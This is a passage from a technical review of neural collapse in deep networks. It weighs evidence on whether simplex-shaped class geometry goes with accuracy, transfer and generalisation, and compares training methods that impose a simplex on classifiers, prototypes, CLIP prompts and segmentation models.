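The toy models saw the same inputs 10,000 times, so they could learn the correct answer for each identification number. No uncertainty then remained, and each label could collapse to a point. Large language models usually see most of their text only once or a few times. A model that sees each passage only once cannot lower its loss by memorising the continuation. It has to predict how likely each continuation is from similar passages, and the example with "he" and "she" shows how this can require spread. The continuation of a text can therefore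 be uncertain for the model even if the training data contains only one. *Structure Before Collapse* names training on fresh data as an open question.

In the toy models, the simplex was generally clearest near the output, and some similarity by meaning remained in earlier layers. Abrahao's shares come from the second-to-last layer, so they may show more category structure than the final vectors contain.

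Finally, the real models have many more classes than dimensions. With about 25,000 tokens, the models Abrahao studied had between 12 and 34 classes per dimension. The closest toy equivalent is the third language, where the narrowest models also had too few dimensions for a simplex. They too kept much of their grouping by meaning to the end of training.

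## Does a closer simplex go with higher accuracy?

Networks closer to collapse are often more accurate, but the relationship is loose and has clear exceptions. Networks also collapse on training data with random labels, which can't help them classify new images, and at least one network kept its accuracy when a penalty prevented collapse. Tight classes on a new task's data usually accompany good performance on that task, but tight classes on the pretraining data can mean that the network has lost useful detail.

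### Test accuracy after training error reaches zero

Papyan and colleagues compared each network's test accuracy at the first epoch with zero training error and at the last epoch. Collapse progressed between those epochs. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.16 | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| FashionMNIST | +0.39 | +0.35 | +0.17 |
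| SVHN (house numbers) | +0.71 | +1.06 | +0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.80 | +0.72 | +0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.82 | +0.02 | -0.63 |
| STL-10 (photographs) | +2.85 | +0.25 | +3.02 |
| ImageNet | +2.86 | -0.96 | -2.66 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 cases and fell in three, with a median change of +0.35 percentage points. Many of the gains are tiny. On CIFAR-10, for example, a gain of 0.05 points is five more correct images out of 10,000 in the test set. On ImageNet, the hardest of these datasets, accuracy fell for two of the three networks.

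Two features of the experiment favour an increase in test accuracy. Papyan and colleagues chose the learning rate by final test error, which selects runs with high accuracy at the end of training. They also cut the learning rate tenfold at two points during training, which often improves test accuracy by itself. A cut after the training error reached zero could therefore explain part of a gain. The experiment has no comparison network that trained equally long without collapsing.

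Papyan and colleagues also tested robustness by finding the smallest change to a test image that altered the predicted class. The required change grew as training continued past zero error, with a median gain of 0.025 relative to the length of the image vector. The objection about training time applies here too.

### Twenty-one language models of the same size

Wu and Papyan found that most collapse measures improved along with validation loss across their full set of language models. But larger models and longer training improve both. To hold size and training length fixed, they trained 21 copies of a two-layer model with 768 numbers per token for one epoch each, varying only the order of the training data.

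For each measure, the table gives R², the share of the variation in validation loss that a straight-line fit explains. Wu and Papyan calculated the p-values by shuffling the pairing of measures and losses 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled pairs had a correlation at least as strong as the original.

| Measure | R² | p-value | Below 0.05/7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread within classes (NC1) | 0.19 | 0.049 | No |
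| Equal lengths of class means (NC2) | 0.03 | 0.49 | No |
| Equal angles (NC2) | 0.22 | 0.032 | No |
| Hyperspherical uniformity | 0.49 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| Alignment of weights and means (NC3) | 0.32 | 0.0063 | Yes |
| Uniform duality | 0.00 | 0.98 | No |
| Nearest-mean agreement (NC4) | 0.49 | 0.0001 | Yes |

Wu and Papyan treat every p-value below 0.05 as significant, which gives five significant results out of seven. Seven independent tests of unrelated quantities would produce at least one such result about 30% of the time. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0071. Hyperspherical uniformity, alignment and nearest-mean agreement remain significant at that threshold, but spread within classes and equal angles do not. The correction is strict when measures overlap, as these do, so the latter two results are still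 weak evidence of a relationship.

Even the strongest results are imprecise with only 21 models. By a standard approximation, an R² of 0.49 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 to 0.76. Some link between nearest-mean agreement and loss is also to be expected, because Wu and Papyan measured both on the validation text. If a model's vectors for new text are close to the right class means, the nearest-mean rule will tend to agree with the model's own predictions, and the loss will tend to be low.

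This test measures loss, which can change without any change in accuracy. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51 on that token, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, but both predict the right token. Wu and Papyan did not test the models on any practical task, and they caution that the result may not carry over to larger models. Still, this is the best available evidence of a link between geometry and performance in transformers of a fixed size. The evidence is stronger for even spacing of the class means than for tight classes.

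### Collapse on training data and on new data

A network can show neural collapse on its training data and still perform poorly on new data. For example, it could store a table of its training images, map each one to the correct corner of a simplex, and map every other image to a random corner. This network would satisfy all four parts of neural collapse on the training set but do no better than guessing on the test set.

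*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) defines collapse separately for new data. In the strong version, a network trained for long enough sends every new input to the point for its most probable class. In the weak version, it sends every new input to one of the class points, whether or not it is the right one. In both definitions, this must hold for a training set of any size. The strong version is unrealistic because a network trained on ten images would then classify new images as well as any classifier could. The weak version is possible in principle, but a network would have to map a continuous range of images to a handful of exact points.

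Hui and colleagues trained convolutional networks on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. The spread within classes shrank much further on training images than on test images, and the test images never came close to collapse. In one network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they compared two versions of collapse, and the test images came close to neither.

Hui and colleagues then varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000. With more images, the networks became more accurate and spread on the test images fell, but spread on the training images rose. Networks that had collapsed more on the training set were therefore less accurate. Spread on the training images probably rose because larger training sets take longer to collapse. The researchers stopped every run at the same small training loss, and expect that this spread would eventually vanish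 for every training set size.

A more extreme case is the random-label experiment described earlier, in which wider networks collapsed more completely. Random labels contain no information about new images, so we should expect about 10% accuracy on the test set, the same as guessing among ten classes. In the same study, networks trained on the real labels with three different optimisers all collapsed, but their test accuracies differed notably.

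Weak patterns in the data can have a similar effect. Suppose each training image has a faint pattern shared by its class and strong noise of its own. A flexible network can use the noise to recognise individual images and still map every class to a single point, but this doesn't help with new images, which contain different noise. *CÆNL* (2026) summarises a theoretical study of shallow networks in which Hong and Ling found that collapse can coexist with poor performance on new data when the signal is weak.

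Collapse is not necessary for good performance either. Hui and colleagues point to earlier work in which models trained for less than one epoch performed as well on new data as models that fitted their training data completely. When training uses each example at most once, there is little chance for the representations of the training set to collapse. Large language models are trained in much the same way, so good ones need not be close to collapse on their training text.

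### Preventing collapse

If collapse causes high accuracy, preventing it should lower accuracy. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They minimised

cross-entropy − λ · NCC

where NCC adds up a version of CDNV over all pairs of classes. Subtracting it rewards the network for spreading out its classes and moving their means closer together. After a brief drop, NCC rose throughout training, and the angles between class means moved away from those of a simplex. Training and validation accuracy stayed the same as in ordinary training.

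This is direct evidence that a network can generalise well without collapsing, but it does not show that separation between classes is unimportant. Like the trace ratio, NCC includes spread in directions that don't affect the classifier. The network could raise NCC by adding spread in those directions while keeping its classes well apart in the directions that determine the prediction. Measuring spread only in the directions that determine the prediction would show how much useful separation the penalty removed.

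*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) compares a ResNet-18 trained with a penalty against collapse to one trained without it. The paper's proposed indicator of generalisation followed nearly the same course during training in both networks. However, the standard network had 50,000 training images and the penalised one had 40,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect on accuracy.

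### Clustering before generalisation

Han and colleagues also studied a transformer during grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. This delay lets researchers see what changes first. They trained a two-layer transformer with AdamW for a million steps on problems such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number. They used half of the problems for training and half for validation.

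NCC began to fall during memorisation, before validation accuracy rose, and then fell sharply when the transformer started to generalise. Early clustering was therefore not enough for good performance on new problems, though it could still have helped the transformer generalise later.

*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) gives collapse a larger role, explaining grokking through the emergence of collapse during training. It includes a theorem about the time scales on which this happens. The disagreement may come partly from the measures. This paper rescales the variance within classes without dividing it by the variance between them, so its measure can reach zero even if all the classes merge into one point, whereas NCC would not. The two measures therefore need not fall at the same time.

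Han and colleagues propose that flatness matters more than collapse. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. They prove that collapse produces flatness in the last layer once the weights are large enough. With k classes, class means of length M and weights equal to the means times a factor λ, their measure of sharpness is at most about

λ²k³M⁴ · exp(−λM²k/(k−1))

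For ten classes and M = 1, doubling λ from 10 to 20 lowers this limit from about 1.5 to 0.00009. This could explain why collapse and good performance often occur together even if collapse is only one of several ways to reach a flat solution.

But the proof does not depend on what the labels mean, so it also applies to a network that has collapsed on random labels. Flatness therefore cannot guarantee good performance on new data either. Han and colleagues accept this and add the condition that the training representations must be typical of the representations of new data.

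Han and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty against flatness. On CIFAR-10, validation accuracy ended at about 60%, compared with 78% at best, and a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes reached about 38% instead of 43%. These results support the importance of flatness, but they note that the penalty conflicts with the ordinary loss. That conflict may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

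### What collapse in pretraining can erase

The case against collapse is stronger when a network has to learn a new task later. Suppose a network learns to sort the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, animals and objects. If it collapses completely on all images, all animals share one representation and all objects share another. A classifier that receives only these representations cannot tell a cat from a horse. It can get at most one class in each group right, so its accuracy on the original ten classes cannot exceed 20%.

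Hui and colleagues tested a milder version of this example. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate four kinds of animals from four kinds of vehicles and saved copies at different stages of training. They then fine-tuned each copy to recognise all eight classes. Copies that had collapsed more on the pretraining data were less accurate after fine-tuning. A small network without convolutions gave the same result on MNIST, where it first learned to separate odd digits from even ones.

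The more collapsed copies had usually trained for longer on the two-group task, so their earlier layers, which fine-tuning also changed, may have become more specialised. Those layers may account for some of the difference in accuracy.

Real networks also stop short of complete collapse, and the remaining spread can contain a surprising amount of detail. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five new labels until the standard measures of NC1 and NC2 indicated collapse. Then they tried to recover the original classes:

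1. They reduced the final representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
2. Within each of the five labels, they used a clustering algorithm to divide the points into two groups, without looking at the original classes.
3. They trained a linear classifier on the full representations, using the ten groups as labels.
4. They matched the groups to the ten original classes in the way that gave the highest accuracy.

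The classifier reached more than 93% accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set, about as high as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Step 4 uses the true classes to name the groups but does not help form them.

Such detail can remain even when the collapse score is almost perfect. For example, two labels might have means at 1 and -1 on a line, each with two subclasses centred 0.01 to either side of the label's mean, with noise of 0.001. The trace ratio is only about 0.0001, but each label's two subclasses are 20 noise standard deviations apart. A linear classifier could separate them almost perfectly, although it would need large weights.

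In Yang and colleagues' networks, the representations clustered by the ten original classes early in training and mainly by the five labels later. The ten clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs. When Yang and colleagues instead split each class at random into two labels, the representations formed ten clusters before they began to separate into twenty. *Structure Before Collapse* reported a similar order in toy language transformers, where groups based on meaning appeared before groups based on labels.

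How much detail survives also depends on how different the subclasses are. Yang and colleagues trained a network on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, each containing five related classes. The representations of bicycles and motorcycles mixed, but remained separate from those of buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also mixed. When the groups contained unrelated classes, the subclasses separated more clearly.

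These findings are consistent with the argument that complete collapse erases detail, since no network collapsed completely. But they show that a representation with a low NC1 value can still be useful for a finer task. Yang and colleagues found the finer clusters in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and their strength depended on the learning rate and weight decay. They did not test transformers. Their proof that subclasses stay separate covers a network with one hidden layer after a limited number of training steps, so it doesn't rule out complete collapse later.

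### Collapse on the new task's own data

A low NC1 means something different when it is measured on a new task's data before any fine-tuning. It shows that the pretrained representation suits the task, because images with the same label already lie close together although the network was not trained on those labels.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, examined both kinds of collapse. They pretrained ResNet50 models on CIFAR-100 in different ways, froze them, and trained linear classifiers on four new tasks. Models with lower NC1 on CIFAR-10 images were more accurate on the new tasks, and the relationship was nearly linear. They found the same pattern in publicly available models trained on ImageNet.

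This suggests a way to rank pretrained models using only the new task's training images, without a held-out test set. But some correlation is to be expected, because Li and colleagues measured NC1 as the pseudoinverse ratio, and a linear classifier should do well almost by definition when that ratio is low. They also report that the correlation was weaker when they measured NC1 on each new task's own images instead of on CIFAR-10.

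Li and colleagues found a similar relationship inside a vision transformer (ViT-B). They trained a linear classifier on each layer's output, and layers with lower NC1 on CIFAR-10 gave higher accuracy. They also tested the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on several datasets. Datasets with lower NC1 had higher accuracy, but this comparison doesn't separate the quality of the representation from the difficulty of the task. A hard task, such as telling similar aircraft apart, tends to produce both high NC1 and low accuracy.

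By contrast, less collapse on the pretraining data went with higher accuracy on a new task, up to a point. Models that had collapsed less on CIFAR-100 did better on CIFAR-10 until their NC1 reached about 1, and worse beyond that. In another set of experiments, the benefit continued past an NC1 of 2. It must end at some level, because an untrained network has a very high NC1 and its representations are poor for any task.

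### Fine-tuned vision transformers

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, ViT-B32, on three tasks: recognising aircraft models, textures and pet breeds. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with NC1 on the fine-tuning data in parentheses.

| What they trained | Aircraft | Textures | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier only | 50.74 (17.90) | 74.92 (1.99) | 92.67 (0.66) |
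| Two-layer classifier only | 51.43 (17.90) | 75.39 (1.99) | 93.71 (0.66) |
| One transformer layer and the classifier | 73.20 (4.75) | 77.51 (1.02) | 93.28 (0.33) |
| The same, with an added skip connection | 73.17 (4.97) | 77.80 (1.13) | 93.46 (0.37) |
| Whole network | 74.58 (3.33) | 77.41 (0.97) | 93.51 (0.14) |

On aircraft, whenever two networks differ in NC1, the one with lower NC1 is more accurate. Most of this pattern comes from the large gap between frozen and fine-tuned networks. On textures, lower NC1 goes with lower accuracy among the three fine-tuned versions, but the differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

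On pets, the most accurate version kept the transformer frozen and used a two-layer classifier. It was one point more accurate than the linear classifier, although NC1 was the same for both because neither method changed the representations. It was also slightly more accurate than full fine-tuning, which had reduced NC1 to 0.14. So once the representations are good, a better classifier can matter as much as tighter classes.

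ResNet50, a convolutional network, was a clearer exception. Fine-tuning all of it on pets lowered NC1 from 1.49 to 0.12 but also reduced test accuracy from 90.89% to 86.25%. Fine-tuning only part of it, with a skip connection, gave an NC1 of 0.39 and an accuracy of 92.07%. Full fine-tuning likely overfit, since it can draw the training images of each class together without learning features that work on new images.

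In a frozen network, NC1 shows how well existing representations suit new labels, but after fine-tuning it partly shows how closely the network has fitted the training set. Li and colleagues relate accuracy to NC1 and not to the angles between class means, so none of these results test the simplex itself.

### What a correlation can show

Model size, training time and regularisation all affect both collapse and accuracy, so the two can move together without either causing the other. For a collapse measure x, a loss y and a third quantity z, such as model size, the correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of z is

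(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

where each r is the ordinary correlation between two quantities. If size has a correlation of 0.9 with both collapse and loss, it alone can produce a correlation of 0.81 between them. That is an R² of about 0.66, higher than any value in the 21-model test, but the remaining correlation is zero.

Wu and Papyan's results on duality show how much this can matter. When model size and training time varied, validation loss was almost unrelated to the alignment of weights and class means, but somewhat related to uniform duality. Among the 21 models of the same size, alignment predicted validation loss with an R² of 0.32, while uniform duality was unrelated to it. Wu and Papyan suggest that model capacity may have produced the earlier link with uniform duality.

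Even among models of the same size, other factors could improve both loss and geometry. For example, some data orders may let a model learn faster during its single epoch. If training progress had a correlation of about 0.84 with both, it could account for all of the R² of 0.49. Training every model to the same loss would not solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in momentum, and the networks reached almost exactly the same training loss but had considerably different collapse measures.

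Comparisons between vision transformers have the same problem, and their results differ on whether a closer simplex goes with higher or lower accuracy. Among the three pretrained ImageNet models described earlier, the most accurate did not have the most even class means. With Laplacian heads, ImageNet accuracy peaked before the simplex was clearest in the plots.

NC1 measured on the new task's data can help someone choose between pretrained models as long as it predicts accuracy, even if these shared causes explain the correlation. But raising accuracy by changing the geometry works only if the geometry itself affects accuracy, and testing that requires an experiment that changes the geometry directly.

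## Does imposing the simplex as a target help?

Building the simplex into training changes the geometry directly, so it can test whether the geometry itself affects accuracy. On balanced image datasets, accuracy usually improves only slightly, and faster training is the more consistent benefit. Accuracy gains are often larger when some classes are rare. Freezing the classifier's weights as a simplex can hurt performance, for example when the network must label individual pixels.

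All the methods below rest on the result that the simplex is optimal for free representations and, as Súkeník and colleagues proved, nearly optimal for some very deep transformers. They act on class weights or class means, whereas Zhang and Papyan's Laplacian heads can affect the simplex only indirectly.

| Method | What stays fixed | What training learns | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed simplex | The last layer's weights | The rest of the network | Convolutional, plus one segmentation transformer |
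| Nearest simplex | The shape of the weights, but not their orientation | The rest of the network | Convolutional only |
| Prototypes on a sphere | The lengths of weights and representations | Their directions | Convolutional only |
| Simplex-anchored prompts | A pretrained model | A few added input vectors | Transformer |
| Simplex penalty on class centres | A second classifier, used only in training | The segmentation network | Both |

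### Fixing the last layer's weights

If training ends with simplex weights anyway, one can set them at the start and never update them. Zhu and colleagues did this with ResNet18 on MNIST and both ResNet18 and ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. Within-class spread and test accuracy ended at the same levels as with learned weights.

Fixing the last layer's weights leaves fewer parameters to train. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Zhu and colleagues calculated reductions of 8.01% for ResNet50, 11.76% for DenseNet169 and 52.56% for the small network ShuffleNet, though they did not train these models. For a base-size vision transformer, the reduction would be less than 1%, because its last layer holds 768,000 of about 86 million weights.

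Reducing the representations to one number per class also cut the parameters of ResNet18 by 20.7% and ResNet50 by 4.45% without lowering accuracy. A transformer's tokens keep the same size through all layers, so the same change would require an extra layer before the classifier.

Fixing the classifier weights to a simplex can reduce accuracy. In *Guiding Neural Collapse*, Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024) trained a VGG13 network on CIFAR-10 with the weights fixed this way, from five random starts. Test accuracy ranged from 56.9% to 90.5%, compared with 89.1% to 91.5% for learned weights. The median training accuracy was 79.36%, so the network often failed to fit even its training images.

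### Turning the simplex towards the representations

A fixed simplex has an arbitrary orientation. Suppose three class means already form an equilateral triangle, but one turned 50 degrees away from the fixed weights. The network then has to rotate all three classes, although their spacing is already perfect. Markou and colleagues instead rotate the simplex to meet the class means. Each training step includes a small optimisation of its own:

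1. Update a running average of each class's representations, subtract the overall mean, and scale the resulting table of class means, H, to length one.
2. Take a standard simplex M, also of length one, and find the rotation U that minimises ‖H − UM‖² + (δ/2)‖U − U_prev‖².
3. Use the rotated simplex as the classifier's weights, and update the rest of the network.

The first term in step 2 measures the distance between the class means and the corners of the simplex. Rotation does not change the length of M, so minimising this distance is the same as maximising the sum of the inner products between class means and their corners. The second term keeps U close to the previous step's rotation, U_prev, because several rotations can fit equally well and jumping between them would destabilise training. Its weight δ is only 0.001. (A singular value decomposition would solve the problem directly, but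 Markou and colleagues use an iterative method.)

After 50 epochs, this method had higher median test accuracy than learned weights in all seven pairings of network and dataset. By epoch 200, it was ahead in only three:

| Dataset and network | Learned weights | Fixed simplex | Nearest simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 83.97 | 84.53 | 84.78 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 90.34 | 72.48 | 90.98 |
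| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 51.29 | 48.03 | 50.52 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG13 | 67.54 | 62.78 | 67.14 |
| STL-10, ResNet50 | 63.60 | 64.33 | 62.75 |
| STL-10, VGG13 | 81.61 | 79.53 | 79.94 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 60.02 | 61.47 | 65.36 |

The gain of more than five points on ImageNet probably also reflects faster training. Markou and colleagues note that earlier work with the same optimiser reached 65.5% with learned weights by epoch 350, while their method peaked at about epoch 80. The baseline is also weak, since a ResNet50 reached 75.4% on ImageNet with ordinary training in another study described below.

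The rotation soon adds almost no time per step. Markou and colleagues also tried passing gradients through the rotation, which raised memory use on CIFAR-100 from 2.7 to 18.9 gigabytes. They did not do this on ImageNet, and it made little difference to performance on small datasets.

### Learning class prototypes on a sphere

A less rigid approach lets training find the simplex but removes ways of lowering the loss without improving the angles. With ordinary cross-entropy, a network can lower the loss by making its scores larger. If weight decay applies only to the classifier, the network can also avoid the penalty by shrinking the classifier's weights and lengthening the representations. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) therefore scales every representation and weight vector to length one and drops the offsets. Each weight vector then serves as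 a prototype, a point on the sphere that stands for its class.

NormFace, an earlier method, applies cross-entropy to these scaled vectors, so each image is compared with every prototype. Koromilas and colleagues reverse the comparison. For an image i of class y, with representation u_i and prototype w_y, their loss NONL is

−log [ exp(w_y·u_i / τ) / Σ exp(w_y·u_j / τ) ], summed over the images j of other classes in the batch.

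The temperature τ controls how strongly the closest images from other classes dominate the sum. In a batch of 1,024 images from ten classes, the loss compares each prototype with about 920 images from other classes, whereas NormFace compares each image with the prototypes of the nine other classes. A second loss, NTCE, also includes images of class y in the sum, which pushes them away from their own prototype. Koromilas and colleagues prove that for balanced classes and free representations, every global optimum of each of the three losses is a collapsed simplex.

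They compared these losses with ordinary cross-entropy and with the method of *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022), which combines a fixed simplex with a loss designed for it. They used ResNet18 on the CIFAR datasets and ResNet50 on ImageNet. For the last column, they froze the pretrained network and trained a new linear classifier on each of eight other tasks.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Mean on new tasks |
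|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.6 | 72.1 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| Fixed simplex with its own loss | 94.4 | 72.1 | 75.4 | 54.6 |
| NormFace | 94.8 | 72.4 | 76.4 | 68.7 |
| NTCE | 94.7 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 68.3 |
| NONL | 94.9 | 73.6 | 76.5 | 70.7 |

On ImageNet, NormFace alone accounts for 1.0 of the 1.3 points gained, so most of the improvement comes from fixing the lengths and dropping the offsets. The reversed comparison matters more on CIFAR-100, but it needs large batches. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, NormFace compares each image with 999 wrong prototypes. In the reversed comparison, each prototype is compared with more wrong images than that only if the batch contains more than about 1,000 images.

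The new losses did produce a clearer simplex. Koromilas and colleagues measured how evenly the CIFAR-100 class means spread over the available directions, on a scale that reaches 99 only for an exact simplex. NONL scored 99.0 and cross-entropy 57.1. The average squared distance between a training image's representation and its prototype was 0.01, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.995. They also applied this scale to the spread within classes, where it is less useful because it counts directions and ignores the amount of spread.

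The fixed-simplex network also scored 94.8 out of 99 for the spacing of its CIFAR-100 class means, but it did worse than cross-entropy on all eight new tasks. A simplex on the original classes therefore cannot by itself explain good transfer, although Koromilas and colleagues present the better results on new tasks as a benefit of collapse. The fixed-simplex method changes both the loss and the weights, so the comparison does not show which change caused the worse results.

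### Anchoring a vision-language transformer

CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, can classify images without a trained last layer. For each class, it turns a caption such as "a photo of a cat" into a vector, then picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's, so the caption vectors serve as classifier weights. Prompt tuning keeps CLIP's weights fixed and trains a few extra input vectors, placed next to the words of the caption or the patches of the image.

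Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning for V-L Models Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, add two penalties to this training. For K classes with caption vectors g and image vectors z, all of length one, the penalties are

- (g_i·g_j + 1/(K−1))², summed over all pairs of classes, which is zero when the caption vectors form a simplex;
- (z·g_k − 1)², summed over the training images, which is zero when every image vector equals the caption vector of its class k.

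If both reached zero, the model would satisfy NC1 to NC3 exactly. The experiments used a CLIP model with a vision transformer and 512-dimensional vectors. Zhu, Li and colleagues tuned prompts on half the classes of each dataset, with at most 16 images per class, and tested the prompts on both halves. The table gives the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two halves, averaged over 11 datasets, for two existing tuning methods.

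| Smallest class relative to largest | MaPLe | MaPLe with penalties | CoCoOp | CoCoOp with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (balanced) | 78.27 | 78.48 | 75.44 | 77.12 |
| 0.05 | 71.12 | 73.09 | 71.31 | 72.40 |
| 0.01 | 69.38 | 71.85 | 68.31 | 70.77 |

With balanced data, the penalties barely helped MaPLe, the stronger method, and lowered its score on three of the 11 datasets. They added about two points when class sizes were unequal. At the strongest imbalance, the simplex penalty alone raised MaPLe's score by 0.64 points, the image penalty alone by 1.05, and the two together by 2.47. Even spacing therefore seems to help, but mainly when combined with a closer match between images and captions.

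The gains were larger on the classes left out of tuning. The penalties never act on those classes, so their spacing can improve only indirectly, through better prompts. In another test, Zhu, Li and colleagues tuned on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which cannot form a simplex in 512 dimensions. At the strongest imbalance, average accuracy on ten other datasets rose from 63.99% to 64.89%, so the target can be useful even when the classes cannot reach it.

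### Rare classes

If a class has 10 of 1,000 training examples, only those 10 pull its learned weight vector closer, while the other 990 can push it away. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) reports that in the most extreme case, where classes have no examples at all, their weight vectors merge into almost a single vector, perpendicular to those of the other classes. This makes sense, since the same examples push all of these vectors and nothing pulls them apart.

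Fixing the classifier weights to a simplex prevents the weights of different classes from merging during training. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* shows that representations treated as free variables then converge to the corners of that simplex, even when some classes have far fewer examples than others. This result applies only to training examples, and a network that has seen only ten images of a class may still represent new images of that class poorly.

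In practice the results are mixed. Koromilas and colleagues trained networks on versions of CIFAR in which the largest class had 10, 50 or 100 times as many images as the smallest:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 10× | 50× | 100× | CIFAR-100, 10× | 50× | 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.1 | 76.8 | 70.2 | 55.5 | 41.5 | 37.4 |
| Fixed simplex with its own loss | 88.0 | 77.8 | 71.3 | 54.4 | 40.6 | 36.2 |
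| NONL | 89.2 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 57.4 | 44.7 | 40.0 |

The fixed simplex raised overall accuracy by about a point on CIFAR-10 when the imbalance was strong, and lowered it by about a point on CIFAR-100. NONL raised overall accuracy throughout. These results do not show how much of each change came from the rare classes.

### Segmentation

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image, so the loss depends on the vector at each position and training acts directly on local representations. The task also violates two conditions that favour a simplex. Its classes are unbalanced, since walls and sky cover far more pixels than lamps do, and they are correlated, since classes such as "road" and "car" tend to appear together.

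Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Imbalanced Semantic Segmentation Through Neural Collapse*, found that the angles between class means were much less even in segmentation than in image classification. They then tried imposing the simplex in two places, the classifier that labels each pixel and an additional classifier, used only in training, that predicts each class from its average representation. The table gives the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. Swin-T is a transformer, and the network used for ScanNet200, a set of 3D scans of rooms, is convolutional.

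| Pixel classifier | Classifier for class averages | ADE20K photographs, Swin-T | ScanNet200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | None | 44.5 | 27.8 |
| Fixed simplex | None | 43.6 | 26.5 |
| Learned | Learned | 43.7 | 26.9 |
| Fixed simplex | Fixed simplex | 44.8 | 28.3 |
| Learned | Fixed simplex | 45.7 | 30.3 |

Fixing the pixel classifier's weights to a simplex lowered both scores. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these weights need to adapt to related classes, but the experiment does not separate this explanation from the effect of unequal class sizes. Adding a second classifier raised both scores when its weights were fixed to a simplex and lowered them when its weights were learned, so the gain depends on the fixed simplex, not just on having a second classifier.

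This comes close to a direct test of even spacing in a transformer. The additional loss depends only on class averages and has the same gradient for every pixel of a class, so it moves the class as a whole without directly pulling its pixels together. It also counts each class once, so 100,000 wall pixels influence it no more than 500 lamp pixels. This equal weighting may explain part of the gain but cannot explain all of it, because the version with learned weights also counts each class once.

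The gains held in larger transformers. On ADE20K, the score rose from 50.0 to 51.2 with Swin-B and from 56.7 to 57.3 with BEiT-L. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, rare classes benefited most. Their score rose from 36.4 to 39.0, while the score for the most common classes stayed at 67.7. The strength of the penalty affected the score, but every strength Zhong and colleagues tried with Swin-T did better than no penalty.

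### Classes with a natural hierarchy

For CLIP, *Cluster-Aware Neural Collapse Prompt Tuning for Long-Tailed Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a compromise between equal spacing and keeping similar classes close. It groups classes by meaning and encourages equal angles between caption vectors only within each group, so unrelated groups don't have to be equally far apart.

To preserve the hierarchy, the vectors of a group need to share a common component, with the equal angles measured around the group's own centre. If a group of five classes instead formed an exact simplex around the origin, the cosine between each pair would be -0.25. The five vectors would sum to zero, so their average cosine with any class outside the group would be zero. Two classes in the group, such as dogs and wolves, would then be farther from each other than the group's classes are, on average,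 from an outside class such as trucks.

### Orientation and class order

Rotating a simplex or reassigning its corners to different classes leaves its shape unchanged. Gao and colleagues tested whether such changes affect accuracy. They generated ten rotated or reordered versions of a target arrangement, fixed each in turn as the classifier's weights, and trained otherwise identical convolutional networks with the same random seed. Training accuracy was essentially 100% every time, but test accuracy varied. The table shows the gap in test accuracy between the best and worst versions, in percentage points, for each of three types of network.

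| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Class order | 0.49–0.71 | 0.84–1.38 |
| Orientation | 0.63–1.73 | 1.16–1.59 |

Networks with the same geometry on the training data can therefore generalise differently. These arrangements were not true simplexes, because Gao and colleagues used only 6 dimensions for 10 classes and 64 for 100, so some pairs of classes were closer together than others. They argue that placing similar classes far apart harms generalisation, much as in the four-class experiment with cats and dogs described earlier. That explanation cannot apply to a true simplex, where all pairs are equally far apart and reordering the classes only rotates or reflects the arrangement.

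The effect of orientation may be little more than chance. Gao and colleagues added a linear layer just before the classifier. Under ordinary SGD, rotating the classifier's weights has the same effect as rotating that layer's starting weights in the opposite direction. Because those starting weights are random, changing the orientation acts much like changing the layer's random seed, even though the seed stays the same. Training each orientation from several seeds would show whether any orientation is consistently better.
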